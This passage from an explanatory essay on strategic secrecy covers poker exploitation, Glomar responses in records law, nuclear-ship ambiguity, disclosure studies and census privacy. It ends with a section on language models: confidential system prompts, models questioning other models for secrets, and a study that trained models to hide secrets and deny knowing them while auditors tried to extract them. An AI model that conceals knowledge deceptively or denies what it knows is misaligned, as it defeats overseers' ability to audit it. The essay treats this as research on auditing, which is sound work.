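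Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model than the restricted Nash response does. In the modified game, the free part of the opponent plays the reply that hurts the restricted Nash response most, so that strategy loses its full exploitability, ε, to the reply. Another strategy that is no more exploitable would lose at most ε to the same reply. If it also won more against the model, it would do better overall in the modified game, and the restricted Nash response wouldn't have been the best strategy there.

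They then chose *p* for each model so that the response's exploitability was close to 100 millibets per hand. The table shows how these strategies did against the program they were meant to exploit and against CFR5, a program they were not designed for.

| Intended opponent | CFR5 wins from it | Best response wins from it | Restricted Nash response wins from it | Best response against CFR5 | Restricted Nash response against CFR5 |
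|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −210 | −23 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −620 | −45 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −331 | −29 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | −87 | −20 |

The restricted response to S1239 even did better against it than the best response did, which can happen because the computer worked from a simplified model of the opponent.

These results show how certain a player must be of her model. Suppose she expects PsOpti4, but there is a probability *q* that her opponent knows her strategy instead. Compared with CFR5, the restricted Nash response wins 49 more if she is right and loses about 100 more if she is wrong, so it is the better choice until *q* reaches about 0.33. The best response wins 101 more than CFR5 if she is right, but full best responses had exploitabilities of several thousand. If its exploitability is 5,000, it is worth using only when *q* is below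 0.02.

Johanson and colleagues varied *p* and plotted each strategy's winnings against its exploitability. The curve rises steeply near the equilibrium and then flattens, so a player can get much of the possible gain by becoming slightly exploitable, but the last part of the gain requires a very large increase in exploitability. A simpler compromise is to toss a biased coin before each hand to choose between the equilibrium and the best response. This gives a straight line between the two, as in the one-bet game. If the best response to A80 has an exploitability of 5,000, a player who wants to keep total exploitability at 100 can use it on only 2% of hands. That would win about 61 from A80, while the restricted Nash response wins 293.

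*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) reports a similar pattern in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. A faster version of the method could win more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while its exploitability stayed close to zero. But against opponents already near equilibrium, its exploitability could exceed its gain, since there was little to win from them.

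The models also helped against unfamiliar opponents. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four restricted Nash responses and let it learn during a match which one worked best. In matches of 1,000 hands against two programs that other people had built, it won more than CFR5 did. None of the four responses had been designed for either opponent. A similar program with four best responses did worse than CFR5 against the same two opponents, probably because the restricted responses exploit only mistakes that many players share.

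### When there is little to go on

Few people get to watch someone play a million hands, and Johanson and Bowling found that the restricted Nash response can fail badly with less data. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made their program both easier to exploit and worse at beating the opponent it was meant to exploit.

The kind of data also mattered. A million games of the opponent playing against a copy of itself were useless, because the opponent never entered many of the situations that a new player might create. The researchers got much better results by watching it play a program that never folded and called or raised at random, because those games showed how the opponent would act in almost every situation.

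A weakness of *p* is that it sets the same confidence for every part of the model. Johanson and Bowling's *data-biased response* sets the confidence separately for each situation, based on how often they have seen the opponent in it. In one version, the confidence starts at zero, rises by a tenth of some maximum with each observation, and stays at the maximum after ten. Where there are no observations, the program plays as if the opponent could do anything.

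With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, this method won slightly more than an equilibrium strategy, and it became only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum confidence was below 100%. It even made some use of the opponent's games against itself. Likewise, a friend who has never questioned a refusal to talk about work may still question a refusal to talk about money.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

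The restricted Nash response carries some risk of doing worse than the equilibrium. In *safe exploitation*, a player tries to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the equilibrium value on average. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) proposes risking only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes.

Suppose the caller in the one-bet game sometimes folds when the bettor hasn't bet, giving up a pot he could have won without paying anything. Once these mistakes have given the bettor 1 more than she would otherwise have expected, she can stop bluffing for four hands. She risks 0.25 on each, so even if the caller has learned her rule and folds every time, she still averages at least 0.75 per hand over the whole session. Winnings from lucky cards don't count toward the 1, because she would have had those on average anyway.

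His habit of calling too often gives her no such reserve. She earns 0.75 against it as long as she plays the equilibrium strategy, so she can't profit from the habit without first taking a risk. Keeping to that strategy also protects her from a caller who calls too often as bait.

Safe exploitation requires knowing the equilibrium value. Jeary and Turrini note in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) that its successes have been in small games whose equilibria are usually known in advance. In large games, even the cautious strategy is only an approximation that somebody could exploit. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore argues that the usual standard of safety is too strict, and proposes a weaker one, under which adapting to an opponent must not make a strategy more exploitable than it already was.

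### A strategy that its owner could publish

In 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. Their program, Cepheus, learned by playing against itself. After each round of play, it worked out how much better each action would have done in each situation, then chose the better actions more often. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and the researchers ran the calculation on 200 computers with 24 processors each.

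They counted the game as solved if a lifetime of play couldn't reveal the difference between their strategy and a perfect one. They imagined an opponent who knows the strategy, always makes the best reply, and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck changes the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds (a big blind is a forced opening bet), so the average result per hand over a lifetime would vary by about 5/√61,000,000, or 0.00064 big blinds. Multiplying by 1.64, for 95% confidence, gives a limit of about 0.001 big blinds per hand.

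The exploitability of Cepheus's strategy is below this limit. With a big blind of $2, an opponent who had memorised the entire strategy would gain less than a fifth of a cent per hand.

The owner could still lose more than that by publishing the strategy, because real opponents make mistakes that they could learn to correct. CFR5 won 93 millibets per hand from A60 without trying to exploit it, and A60's designers could have used a published equilibrium strategy to correct their program. Low exploitability limits how far the owner's winnings can fall below the equilibrium value, but it doesn't protect the extra winnings that come from opponents' mistakes.

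Human players face the same choice. A columnist in Card Player explains that a two-player game with no house fee has a strategy you could reveal to your opponent without losing in the long run. He also describes an opponent who folded about two thirds of the time. In theory, the columnist should have bet every hand against this man, but he held back.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover conversation

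The equilibrium strategy is safe in two-player poker because any money the opponent loses by departing from his best reply goes to the bettor. But in a conversation, a friend who misreads a refusal can hurt both people.

Outside zero-sum games, equilibrium strategies can also do badly against each other. Suppose two friends can either never ask about each other's evenings or ask and answer freely. Each gets 2 if they follow the same custom and 0 otherwise. Both customs are equilibria, but if one friend never discusses evenings and the other expects answers, both get 0, even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where a strategy from one equilibrium does just as well against a strategy from another. The most either friend can guarantee is 1 on average, by choosing a custom at random, but they would do better to ask each other which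 custom to follow.

Damer and Gini adapted the poker methods to two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Their program combines its confidence in a prediction of the opponent with the amount of risk it will tolerate. It tries to do well against the predicted behaviour, to do well against an opponent who replies in his own best interest, and to limit the damage in the worst case. In poker the last two aims are the same, because an opponent who pursues his own interest does as much harm as he can. A friend who pursues his own interest usually doesn't, so preparing for the worst he could do would make the holder far too guarded. Unlike a poker player, the holder may also gain by announcing a rule to such a friend.

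At a table of three, a careful player can also lose money to one opponent because of the other's mistake. Similarly, a holder who never discusses their evenings with friends may keep a secret from each friend individually, but still lose it when one of them exchanges information with the holder's flatmate.

Poker players also get a new deal after every hand. If an opponent sees through a bluff, the bettor loses one pot, and her next cards are unrelated to the ones he saw. Her losses and winnings are both in chips, so she can weigh them against each other when deciding how many to risk. If an employer finds out about a job interview, the employee who kept it secret can't offset that with the goodwill from a year of easy conversations.

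## Public records: what happened to governments and firms that withheld

A government that refuses to answer a question may have to defend the same refusal for years, to people who have kept its earlier letters. The best-documented refusal is the Glomar response, which American agencies have used for half a century.

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, and the CIA decided to raise it without telling the Soviet Union. According to OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the federal office that mediates disputes over records requests, the billionaire Howard Hughes provided the cover story by announcing that a new ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, would collect minerals from the ocean floor. The salvage began in June 1974. The press learned of it after burglars took papers about the project from Hughes's office, and the story came out in February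 1975 despite the CIA's efforts to stop it.

A journalist, Ann Phillippi, then used the Freedom of Information Act to request documents about the ship and about the CIA's attempts to censor the press (Unredacted, *Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, 2014). The Act requires federal agencies to release records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that it had any such records, but that if it did, they would be classified. Companies had used this phrase to avoid answering reporters since at least 1911, but no agency had used it in response to a records request.

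Phillippi sued. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the appeals court in Washington compared her request to asking for a document that reads either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not". She accepted that an agency might sometimes have to withhold even that, and the court agreed. But according to *Glomar*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court required the CIA to file a public affidavit explaining, in as much detail as possible, why it could not answer. When the case went back to the lower court, the government dropped its refusal to answer and admitted the CIA's role, though it kept withholding many of the records.

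### The same answer with and without records

When an agency withholds a record in the ordinary way, it confirms that the record exists. A Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that the record exists, is for cases where confirming it would itself cause harm. It works only if the agency also gives it when it has no records.

Agencies sometimes have reason to hide even the fact that they have no records. In *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability v. DOJ*, which the appeals court decided in July 2025, a privacy group had asked several agencies for records on the surveillance of 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the case, the agencies reasoned that people who dealt with those members would learn that someone might be listening to them if the agencies confirmed having records,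 and would learn which conversations were safe if the agencies said they had none.

PPSA argued that the agencies should at least have searched their files before refusing. The court disagreed, because reporting the outcome of a search would confirm or deny that records existed. USPS likewise tells its staff that they needn't search before refusing to confirm or deny that records exist. In its application to the Supreme Court (2025), PPSA asked for more time to challenge the ruling.

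An agency that refuses without searching does what simulatable auditing requires, since its decision depends only on the question. A private search would do no harm if the agency gave the same answer whatever it found. But an official who finds nothing may be tempted to say so to be helpful, and an unusually slow reply might suggest that the search found something.

Agencies also publish much of the rule. The CIA's website lists ten subjects on which it will neither confirm nor deny having records. The FBI explains its refusals in its letters. When Aaron Greenspan requested its file on Bola Tinubu, now the president of Nigeria, the FBI called its refusal a "standard response to such requests" and told him not to infer from it that records did or didn't exist. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes similar wording from the Drug Enforcement Administration in *Greenspan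 v. Executive Office for U.S. Attorneys* (2025).

In that case the FBI was protecting someone's privacy rather than a spying operation. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) told law enforcement agencies that they might need to refuse in this way when someone asked for records on a politician, a businessman or an ordinary citizen. The worry is what the public will infer from the mere presence of a person's name in a police file. According to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Counselor* (1989), the response suits requests for law enforcement records on any living person other than the requester, unless that person has consented.

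A refusal can still leak information through the reason an agency gives for it. MuckRock, a news site that helps people file records requests, reported that the FBI had answered dozens of requests about online drug markets by refusing to confirm or deny that it had records. The FBI cited an exemption for ongoing proceedings, which suggested that there were proceedings. To hide which requests involve real records, an agency has to give the same reason every time as well as the same refusal.

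For a few kinds of record, Congress went further and let agencies treat them as if the Act didn't cover them. An agency could then tell the requester that no responsive records existed. The Department of Justice warned that every agency that might ever use this power had to word its letters consistently, or the protection could be "undermined, even indirectly". This was pooling by a misleading denial, and it worked only on people who hadn't heard of the power. In 2012, after a judge criticised the government for misleading a court in this way, the department told agencies to add a notice to all their replies, saying that such exclusions exist and that requesters should not take the notice as a sign that any excluded records do. The denial is now much closer to a refusal, and it protects the records even from requesters who know the rule.

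### When the secret is already out

A requester can defeat a Glomar response by showing that the government has already admitted the fact. Courts call this *official acknowledgment* and apply a strict test for it. The earlier disclosure must be as specific as the information the requester wants, must match it, and must have come through an official and documented channel.

The leading case is *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), about drones used to kill particular people. The CIA refused to say whether it had documents on drone strikes, arguing that the answer would reveal whether it had an interest in them. But the appeals court thought the president and other officials had already made that interest obvious by speaking publicly about the strikes. Although no official had mentioned documents, the only harm the CIA had claimed was that people would learn of its interest. The court therefore called the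 refusal "neither logical nor plausible".

| What had already come out | What the court decided about the refusal |
|---|---|
| A former CIA director had testified to Congress on part of the subject (*Wolf v. CIA*, 2007) | rejected it for that part |
| Officials had discussed drone strikes (*ACLU v. CIA*, 2013) | rejected it |
| The White House press secretary had described the CIA's part in a raid in Yemen (*ACLU v. DoD*, 2018) | rejected it |
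| President Trump had tweeted about an alleged CIA programme to arm Syrian rebels (*New York Times v. CIA*, 2018) | upheld it |
| A Senate committee had described the CIA's control of prisoners at Guantanamo (*Connell v. CIA*, 2024) | upheld it |
| The Justice Department had filed court papers describing an investigation (*Greenspan*, 2025) | rejected it for the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, upheld it for the CIA |

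In the Greenspan case, prosecutors had sued in 1993 to seize money from Tinubu's bank accounts. Their complaint included a tax agent's sworn statement describing the work of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. Both agencies belong to the Justice Department, so the court held them to what the department's lawyers had filed.

The Guantanamo case shows how little this test can depend on what people actually know. A Senate report had referred to the CIA's "operational control" over fourteen detainees, and a lawyer for one of them asked the CIA for records about it. According to Judge Garcia, the CIA identified three documents that were already public or cleared for release and refused to confirm or deny any secret connection. The court upheld the refusal because the CIA itself had acknowledged nothing. On its *Connell v. CIA* page, the ACLU of D.C. objects that the court ignored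 all evidence from outside the CIA.

A requester may be almost certain of a fact and still meet a legally valid refusal to confirm it. Courts have held that logical deductions don't count as acknowledgment. A Glomar response can't lower anyone's suspicion, which was already high in these cases. It does withhold the official admission, which can matter because a foreign government can ignore a newspaper report more easily than a public statement by the CIA. But that benefit is different from keeping the fact secret.

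A requester who defeats the refusal may still get little. The agency then has to review the records, and it can withhold each of them under another exemption. The CIA has also used a "no number, no list" reply, in which it admits to having some records but won't say how many or of what kind. The requesters in *James Madison Project v. CIA* (2025) objected to this reply as well, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the case.

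### How often agencies use it

Agencies don't have to report their Glomar responses, so the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked all of them for their figures and published the results in *We FOIA'd every federal agency for their 'Glomar' responses*. Nearly 300 agencies and offices replied. They had issued more than 5,000 Glomar responses in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. The National Security Agency issued over 2,700 of these, while about two thirds of the respondents issued none. Excluding the NSA's, 79% of the responses cited the exemption for law enforcement records and 66% cited personal privacy; many cited both. The Department of Veterans Affairs issued 202.

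The FBI declined to supply its figures and the CIA had not finished answering, so the true total is higher. OGIS published a frequent requester's own count, which partly fills the gap. Nearly 20% of the CIA's replies to this requester were Glomar responses, up from roughly 5% between 2011 and 2016. From 2017, one in ten of the FBI's replies to the requester were also Glomar responses.

These counts can't show whether agencies overuse the response. Requesters may have started asking about more sensitive subjects, and nobody outside an agency can check how many of the refusals covered real records. The court cases can't show this either, because they come from the few people with the evidence, money or patience to sue.

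Critics object that the response also hides misconduct. Once an agency refuses to say whether it has records, the requester can't dispute how it handled any particular one. The ACLU of D.C. says that a Glomar response completely defeats a request, and the ACLU criticized the Guantanamo ruling in *Appeals Court Allows CIA to Continue Abusing Glomar Responses to Evade Accountability*. Conservative groups complain too. In *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI's Stonewalling over Payments* (2026), the New Civil Liberties Alliance described its suit over payments that the FBI reportedly made to social media companies. According to the group, the FBI refused to confirm or deny having any records, although it has said publicly for years that it reimburses such companies for the cost of answering legal demands. The group was still asking for a ruling in June 2026.

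Giving the same refusal to similar requests can protect a secret, but it can also get an agency into legal trouble. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, pointed to six similar refusals from four parts of the Justice Department, all concerning publicly known investigations of officials. It argued that they revealed a blanket policy, which would be unlawful because an agency should not normally refuse to confirm an investigation that is already public. The Department of Justice's summary of *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. DOJ* (2025) records that the judge let this claim proceed but dismissed a separate one about the FBI because its three replies varied too much to show a policy. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ May Be Acting 'Inconsistently' on FOIA Matters, Judge Says* (2026) reports that she ruled a year later that the department must keep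 defending the case.

Some local agencies have copied the response of neither confirming nor denying that records exist, which was first used for records about a nuclear submarine. Two Muslim men asked the New York police for any records of surveillance of themselves, and in *Abdur-Rashid v. NYPD* (2018) the state's highest court allowed the police to give this response. New York judges haven't all agreed, and MuckRock reported a ruling that the police couldn't use it to keep surveillance records secret. The police have a reason to refuse, since a plotter would like to know whether they are watching him. But a city police force deals with the same residents every day, and those residents have fewer ways to check on it if it won't admit what files it keeps.

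Courts usually compromise by narrowing the set of questions an agency may refuse to answer. In 1995 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the Customs Service could not issue a blanket refusal to confirm or deny that it had records on Ross Perot, the former presidential candidate. Records linking him to a crime would be sensitive, but the requesters also wanted records of his reported offers to help catch drug smugglers. OGIS explains that agencies now split such requests, answering one part normally and neither confirming nor denying the rest. The agency loses no secrecy as long as it splits requests by what the requester asked and not by what is in the files.

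### A warship that New Zealand turned away

From the late 1950s, the United States Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. It gave the same answer whether or not a ship carried them, so even people who knew the policy could not tell from the answer which ships did.

In 1984 New Zealanders elected a Labour government under David Lange, which had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The United States then proposed a visit by the USS *Buchanan*, an ageing destroyer with conventional engines. It could fire nuclear depth charges but probably wasn't carrying any. Because the Americans wouldn't say whether it was, the New Zealanders couldn't be sure, and in February 1985 Lange's government refused the visit.

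Even if the *Buchanan* carried no nuclear weapons, the Americans had reason not to tell New Zealand so. If they had, every later refusal to discuss a ship would have suggested that it was carrying them, and other allies would have asked for the same assurance.

The United States responded by cancelling joint exercises and cutting back the intelligence it shared, and in 1986 it suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty. New Zealand put its ban into law the next year. The Navy had designed its policy for an asker who wanted information, but New Zealand could make an answer a condition of entry.

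The case doesn't show what harm a more open policy would have done. Lange's government also banned nuclear-powered ships, so the allies might have quarrelled anyway. The same American silence did far less damage with Japan, which also had a policy against nuclear weapons entering its territory but preferred not to infer that any had. Its government reasoned that the Americans had promised to consult it before bringing any in and hadn't consulted it, so there were none. In 2010 an official Japanese panel found evidence of a tacit understanding to leave the matter alone.

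The dispute eased after the United States removed the weapons. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships and attack submarines, and the Navy had removed them by mid-1992. The Navy now says its general policy is not to deploy nuclear weapons on such vessels, but it still won't discuss specific ones. New Zealand's law also helps, because it lets the prime minister use whatever information is available to decide whether to admit a ship, without asking the Americans for a declaration. In 2016 the destroyer USS *Sampson* became the first American warship to visit New Zealand in more than thirty years. Congress has since ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for use at sea, due in the 2030s, which could revive the dispute.

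### Films without reviews and restaurants without grades

New Zealand understood what the Navy's silence could mean, but cinema audiences often seem not to notice when a studio withholds a film from critics. Studios usually show critics a film before it opens, but they sometimes hold back one they expect critics to dislike, which is called a cold opening. By the unraveling argument, audiences should assume that such a film is bad, and the studio should gain nothing by holding it back.

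*To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), by Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, examined 1,303 films that opened widely in the United States. It compared films that were withheld from critics before release with screened films that had similar reviews, using reviews written after release for the withheld films. Withholding a film was associated with 20% to 30% higher US box-office revenue. Viewers also rated the withheld films lower than their reviews would predict, which suggests that they had hoped for something better.

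This wasn't a controlled experiment, because studios choose which films to withhold. They may pick films whose fans would have come whatever the critics wrote, such as horror films for teenagers. But Brown and colleagues found no similar gain in foreign cinemas or home rental, where reviews had usually appeared by the time the film did. A loyal audience should have raised sales there too. The evidence therefore favours the explanation that askers are naive, which agrees with the results of the number game in the laboratory.

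It is odd, then, that studios showed the great majority of their films to critics. They may have overestimated their audiences, or feared that people would catch on if they withheld every bad film.

Silence is harder to interpret with restaurants. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants decide whether to have their hygiene inspection grades posted online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2018) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose, but among those with an A, the cleanest disclosed less often than those that had only just earned it. The researchers think the best restaurants were showing that they didn't need a grade, while those near the borderline used it to stand out from worse ones. Someone who assumed that every missing grade was a D would have badly misjudged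 some of the cleanest restaurants. The study recorded only what owners did, so it doesn't show how diners interpreted a missing grade.

Los Angeles County began issuing grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Some of its cities required restaurants to display them, while others left it to the owners. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose under both arrangements, which makes sense if owners expected customers to notice a missing card. Jin and Leslie also reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%, a result that researchers cited for years as proof that disclosure works. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined the result with more data and traced the fall to a salmonella outbreak in southern California that had raised admissions before the grade cards were introduced. After accounting for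 the outbreak, they found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

### A secret formula for choosing whom to audit

While studios and restaurants hide facts about what they sell, the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, hides a rule. The rule is a formula that gives each tax return a score, called a DIF score, for how much it appears to need an audit. The agency develops the formula by auditing a random sample of returns and keeps the details secret.

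Courts have accepted the IRS's reason for withholding its method of scoring tax returns, which is that a dishonest taxpayer who knew the method could adjust a return to get a lower score. A judge repeated this reason in a September 2025 ruling, which the Department of Justice summarises in *Grand Marina Investments v. IRS* (2025). A law also protects the agency's standards for choosing which returns to audit if disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement. Congress added this protection in 1981, after a couple, Susan and Philip Long, had won access in court to some of the underlying data.

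Taxpayers could exploit the scoring formula if they worked it out, but the chance of that is probably low. The agency audits well under 1% of individual returns each year, and a taxpayer may not hear for a year or more, so one person can learn very little by trial and error. A firm that prepares thousands of returns could learn more by comparing those that led to audits with those that didn't. The random audits are robust because knowing about them doesn't help anyone avoid them, but they are a poor way to catch cheats, since most of the people they pick will have done little wrong.

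Nobody has compared tax receipts under a secret audit formula with receipts under a published one, so the idea that publishing it would lower receipts is a prediction, though a plausible one. The bank that hid its loan formula shows that secrecy can also do harm, which would be hard to see in tax collection. For example, an honest taxpayer who guesses wrongly about what attracts an audit may give up a deduction that the law allows.

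Judges have only sometimes let the tax agency keep its methods secret. Bloomberg Government's *Court Rejects Request for Employee Retention Credit Guidelines* (2026) reports that the agency could withhold its staff's instructions for reviewing claims for a pandemic tax credit. But the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview* lists a split decision of October 2026 on a request for the "data cards" that describe the agency's AI models. The same month, a federal appeals court partly revived a suit to make the federal disaster agency publish the "secret rules" it allegedly uses to decide who gets relief. The argument for secrecy is weaker for disaster relief than for choosing audits, because a disaster victim who knows the rules can use them to make a valid claim.

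### The census publishes its method

The Census Bureau has tried both approaches. It promises to keep people's answers confidential, but it also publishes billions of statistics, some for single city blocks. In the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, it protected people mainly by *swapping*. Before making the tables, it exchanged the records of some households, especially ones that stood out, with those of similar households elsewhere. It told the public about the swapping but kept secret how many households it swapped and how it chose them.

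The Bureau's researchers then attacked the 2010 results. Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, used 34 sets of published tables to work out individual records of age, sex, race, ethnicity and block. They report that an outsider could verify that every record was correct in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. In those blocks, the outsider could also infer with 95% accuracy the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from their neighbours. The attack didn't require knowing the swapping rate, so keeping the rate secret hadn't prevented it.

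Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued, against the Bureau's earlier account of the attack, that many of the reconstructed records would have matched a real person by chance, because most blocks contain people of common ages. The later figures for people who differ from their neighbours are less open to this objection, since a guess based on the neighbours would get them wrong. But the researchers who ran this test could check their results against the confidential records, and the test doesn't show that anyone outside the Bureau has ever carried out such an attack.

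For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to differential privacy, adding random noise to its counts, and published the algorithm, its settings and the code. It kept only the random draws and the original records secret. It added no noise to each state's total population, because those totals determine how many seats a state gets in Congress.

Publishing the settings lets anyone calculate how strong the privacy guarantee is, which no outsider could do under the old method. The Bureau gave the main population file for redrawing electoral districts an ε of 17.14. That allows the published data to multiply the odds that a guess about one person is right by up to e^17.14, or about 28 million. Any real attack would probably achieve far less, because this is a limit on the worst case across all the tables together, but the formal guarantee by itself is weak.

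Most of the objections were about accuracy. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using the method, but a federal court ruled against the state in June 2021. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested an early version and warned that the noise could make it impossible to draw districts with equal populations, and that it distorted counts depending on a neighbourhood's racial and political mix. The Bureau then used less noise for the final figures.

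The Bureau had also run the new algorithm on the 2010 census, which allowed a nearly controlled comparison with swapping. In *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024), Kenny, McCartan and colleagues found that the new method's finished data were about as accurate as swapping's. Both methods' errors were generally no larger than other errors in the census, although they could be substantial for places with few people. So at the settings the Bureau finally chose, the robust method seems to have sacrificed little accuracy overall. Researchers can also allow for the new method's noise because they know its size, which they couldn't do with swapping because its rate was secret.

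The Bureau hasn't extended the method to the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey. In 2022 it said the science wasn't ready, and the survey still relies on older techniques. The 2020 method remains in dispute, and plaintiffs in Florida challenged it in a new lawsuit in 2025.

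## Language models: how well they keep secrets, and from whom

The Census Bureau could keep its swapping rate secret for decades. But a company that offers a language model to the public reveals much of the model's rule even if it publishes nothing, because anyone can question the model and see how it responds.

| What an asker can study | Model with public weights | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the developer has published | yes, if there are any | yes, if there are any |
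| The weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds | yes | no |
| Answers to the same question, asked thousands of times | yes, without limit | yes, but the company can log, limit or block the questions |
| Other copies that follow the same policy | yes | yes, until the company changes the model |

Repeating a question works much better on a model than on a friend. A friend would become suspicious after a few times, but a model usually starts each conversation with no memory of the last one. Someone who asks 1,000 times can estimate its refusal rate to within about three percentage points.

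If a model refuses at random, each new conversation also brings a new random draw, so the refusals soon stop hiding a secret from someone who asks again in new conversations. The company can prevent this by making the draw once for each product and reusing it.

Copies of a model share a policy, so someone can learn it from one copy and use it against another. Suppose many people let the same model bargain for them, and it always opens at 80% of the most its user will pay. A car dealer can discover this by giving his own copy some invented limits. When a customer's copy offers $8,000, he knows the customer will go up to $10,000. The model could avoid revealing the limit in its first offer by opening at the same price for every user. But it still has to stop bidding at the limit, so a dealer willing to risk the sale can find it by holding out for more.

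### Declining to tell and denying there is anything to tell

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually gives the model written instructions that users don't see. The developers of the two best-known model families have published what a model should do when a user asks about those instructions.

Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude may decline to share its instructions or to say which company's model a product uses. But it should basically never lie, so it can't claim to have no instructions when it has some, and it shouldn't deny being Claude.

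In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI also tells its models to refuse when users probe for confidential instructions, without confirming or denying anything about the contents, and, by default, not to mislead users. One of its examples is a customer service assistant with refund rules that customers might exploit if they knew them.

Suppose 100 shops use such assistants, and 60 give them confidential instructions. Ten of those 60 shops tell the assistant to favour their own brand. A customer asks, "Were you told to recommend your own brand?"

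| When the assistant refuses to answer | Assistants that refuse | Chance that a refusal hides an own-brand instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the true answer is yes | 10 | 100% |
| Whenever its instructions are confidential | 60 | 17% |
| Always | 100 | 10% |

A model that follows OpenAI's wording exactly falls in the second row, because it refuses even when a truthful "no" would please the customer. This pools all the shops with confidential instructions. Anthropic's ban on lying is compatible with any of the three rows. An assistant that says "no" whenever that is true and refuses otherwise never lies, but its refusals reveal that the answer is "yes". Claude therefore pools the shops only if it also refuses when the answer is a harmless "no".

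Neither rule hides the existence of instructions. An honest assistant can say it has no instructions only when that is true, so refusing to answer shows that it has some. This matters little when most commercial products have instructions, but it would matter to a shop that wanted its assistant to seem free of them. To hide their existence, the assistant would have to lie, or every assistant would have to refuse to answer, including those without instructions.

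These documents describe how developers want their models to behave. A model may behave differently, especially when a user is trying to get it to break the rules, so someone who has read a rule still needs to test whether the model follows it.

### Models questioning models

In *AIDG*, Sakhawat, Sadab and Shahriar (2026) had six models play 439 games against each other, in which one model held a secret and another tried to get it. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Granite-3.3-8B.

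In the first game, the holder's secret was a fact such as "The alarm code ends with 42". The holder could be vague or change the subject, but its instructions forbade lying. A separate model checked each turn for leaks. Holders won 252 of 289 games.

Askers won far more often when they already knew the secret. In about half of the games, the researchers told the asker the secret and asked it to get the holder to confirm it. These askers won 21.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% for askers who started with no information. Sakhawat and colleagues describe confirmation as 7.75 times more effective, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the win rate was about six times as high.

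An asker who already knew the secret gained only an admission, which is also what the CIA withholds when it refuses to confirm something newspapers have reported. But the gap should concern anyone keeping a secret from someone with a good guess, such as a witness whom a lawyer is questioning about an affair. The researchers warn that resisting uninformed askers doesn't show that a model can resist partly informed ones.

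The second game was a version of Twenty Questions. The holder had one of 100 words for physical objects and had to answer truthfully with "yes", "no" or "maybe". The asker had 15 questions and then one guess. Holders won 128 of 150 games, but this is weak evidence of their ability to keep secrets. Fifteen yes-or-no questions can in principle distinguish 32,768 objects, so a good asker should often have won.

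In 62 of those 150 games, the asker lost by breaking a rule against naming an object before its final guess. Llama 4 Maverick and Granite each did this in 72% of their games as asker, while Qwen3-235B never did. Askers won 25% of the other 88 games.

The researchers rated each model in both roles, on a scale like the one used for chess players. The ratings varied much more for asking (a standard deviation of 53.3 points) than for holding secrets (1.9 points), and Granite did as well as GPT-5 at holding secrets. Keeping a secret in these games may need little skill, or the askers may have been too weak to reveal differences between the holders. All six models are at least a year old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Tests that use only a fixed set of attackers tend to make a defence look stronger than it is.

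Every game also contained a secret, so a holder could be evasive from the start without revealing whether it had anything to hide. To test for meta-inference, the researchers would have to include holders with no secret and ask the other side whether the holder had one. They would also have to penalise unhelpful answers, because otherwise a holder would do best by telling nobody anything useful.

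### Auditors looking for a known secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while refusing to reveal it. One gave hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed a coded instruction, such as to reply in Polish, without explaining it. The third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender, but denied knowing it.

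The researchers then had a smaller model act as an auditor and guess the secret. They told it what kind of secret to look for, so it would have guessed the user's gender correctly half the time by chance. When the secretive model refused a direct question, the auditor learned nothing about the secret from the refusal alone. With the best methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. Most methods did poorly on the secret word, although some combinations did better.

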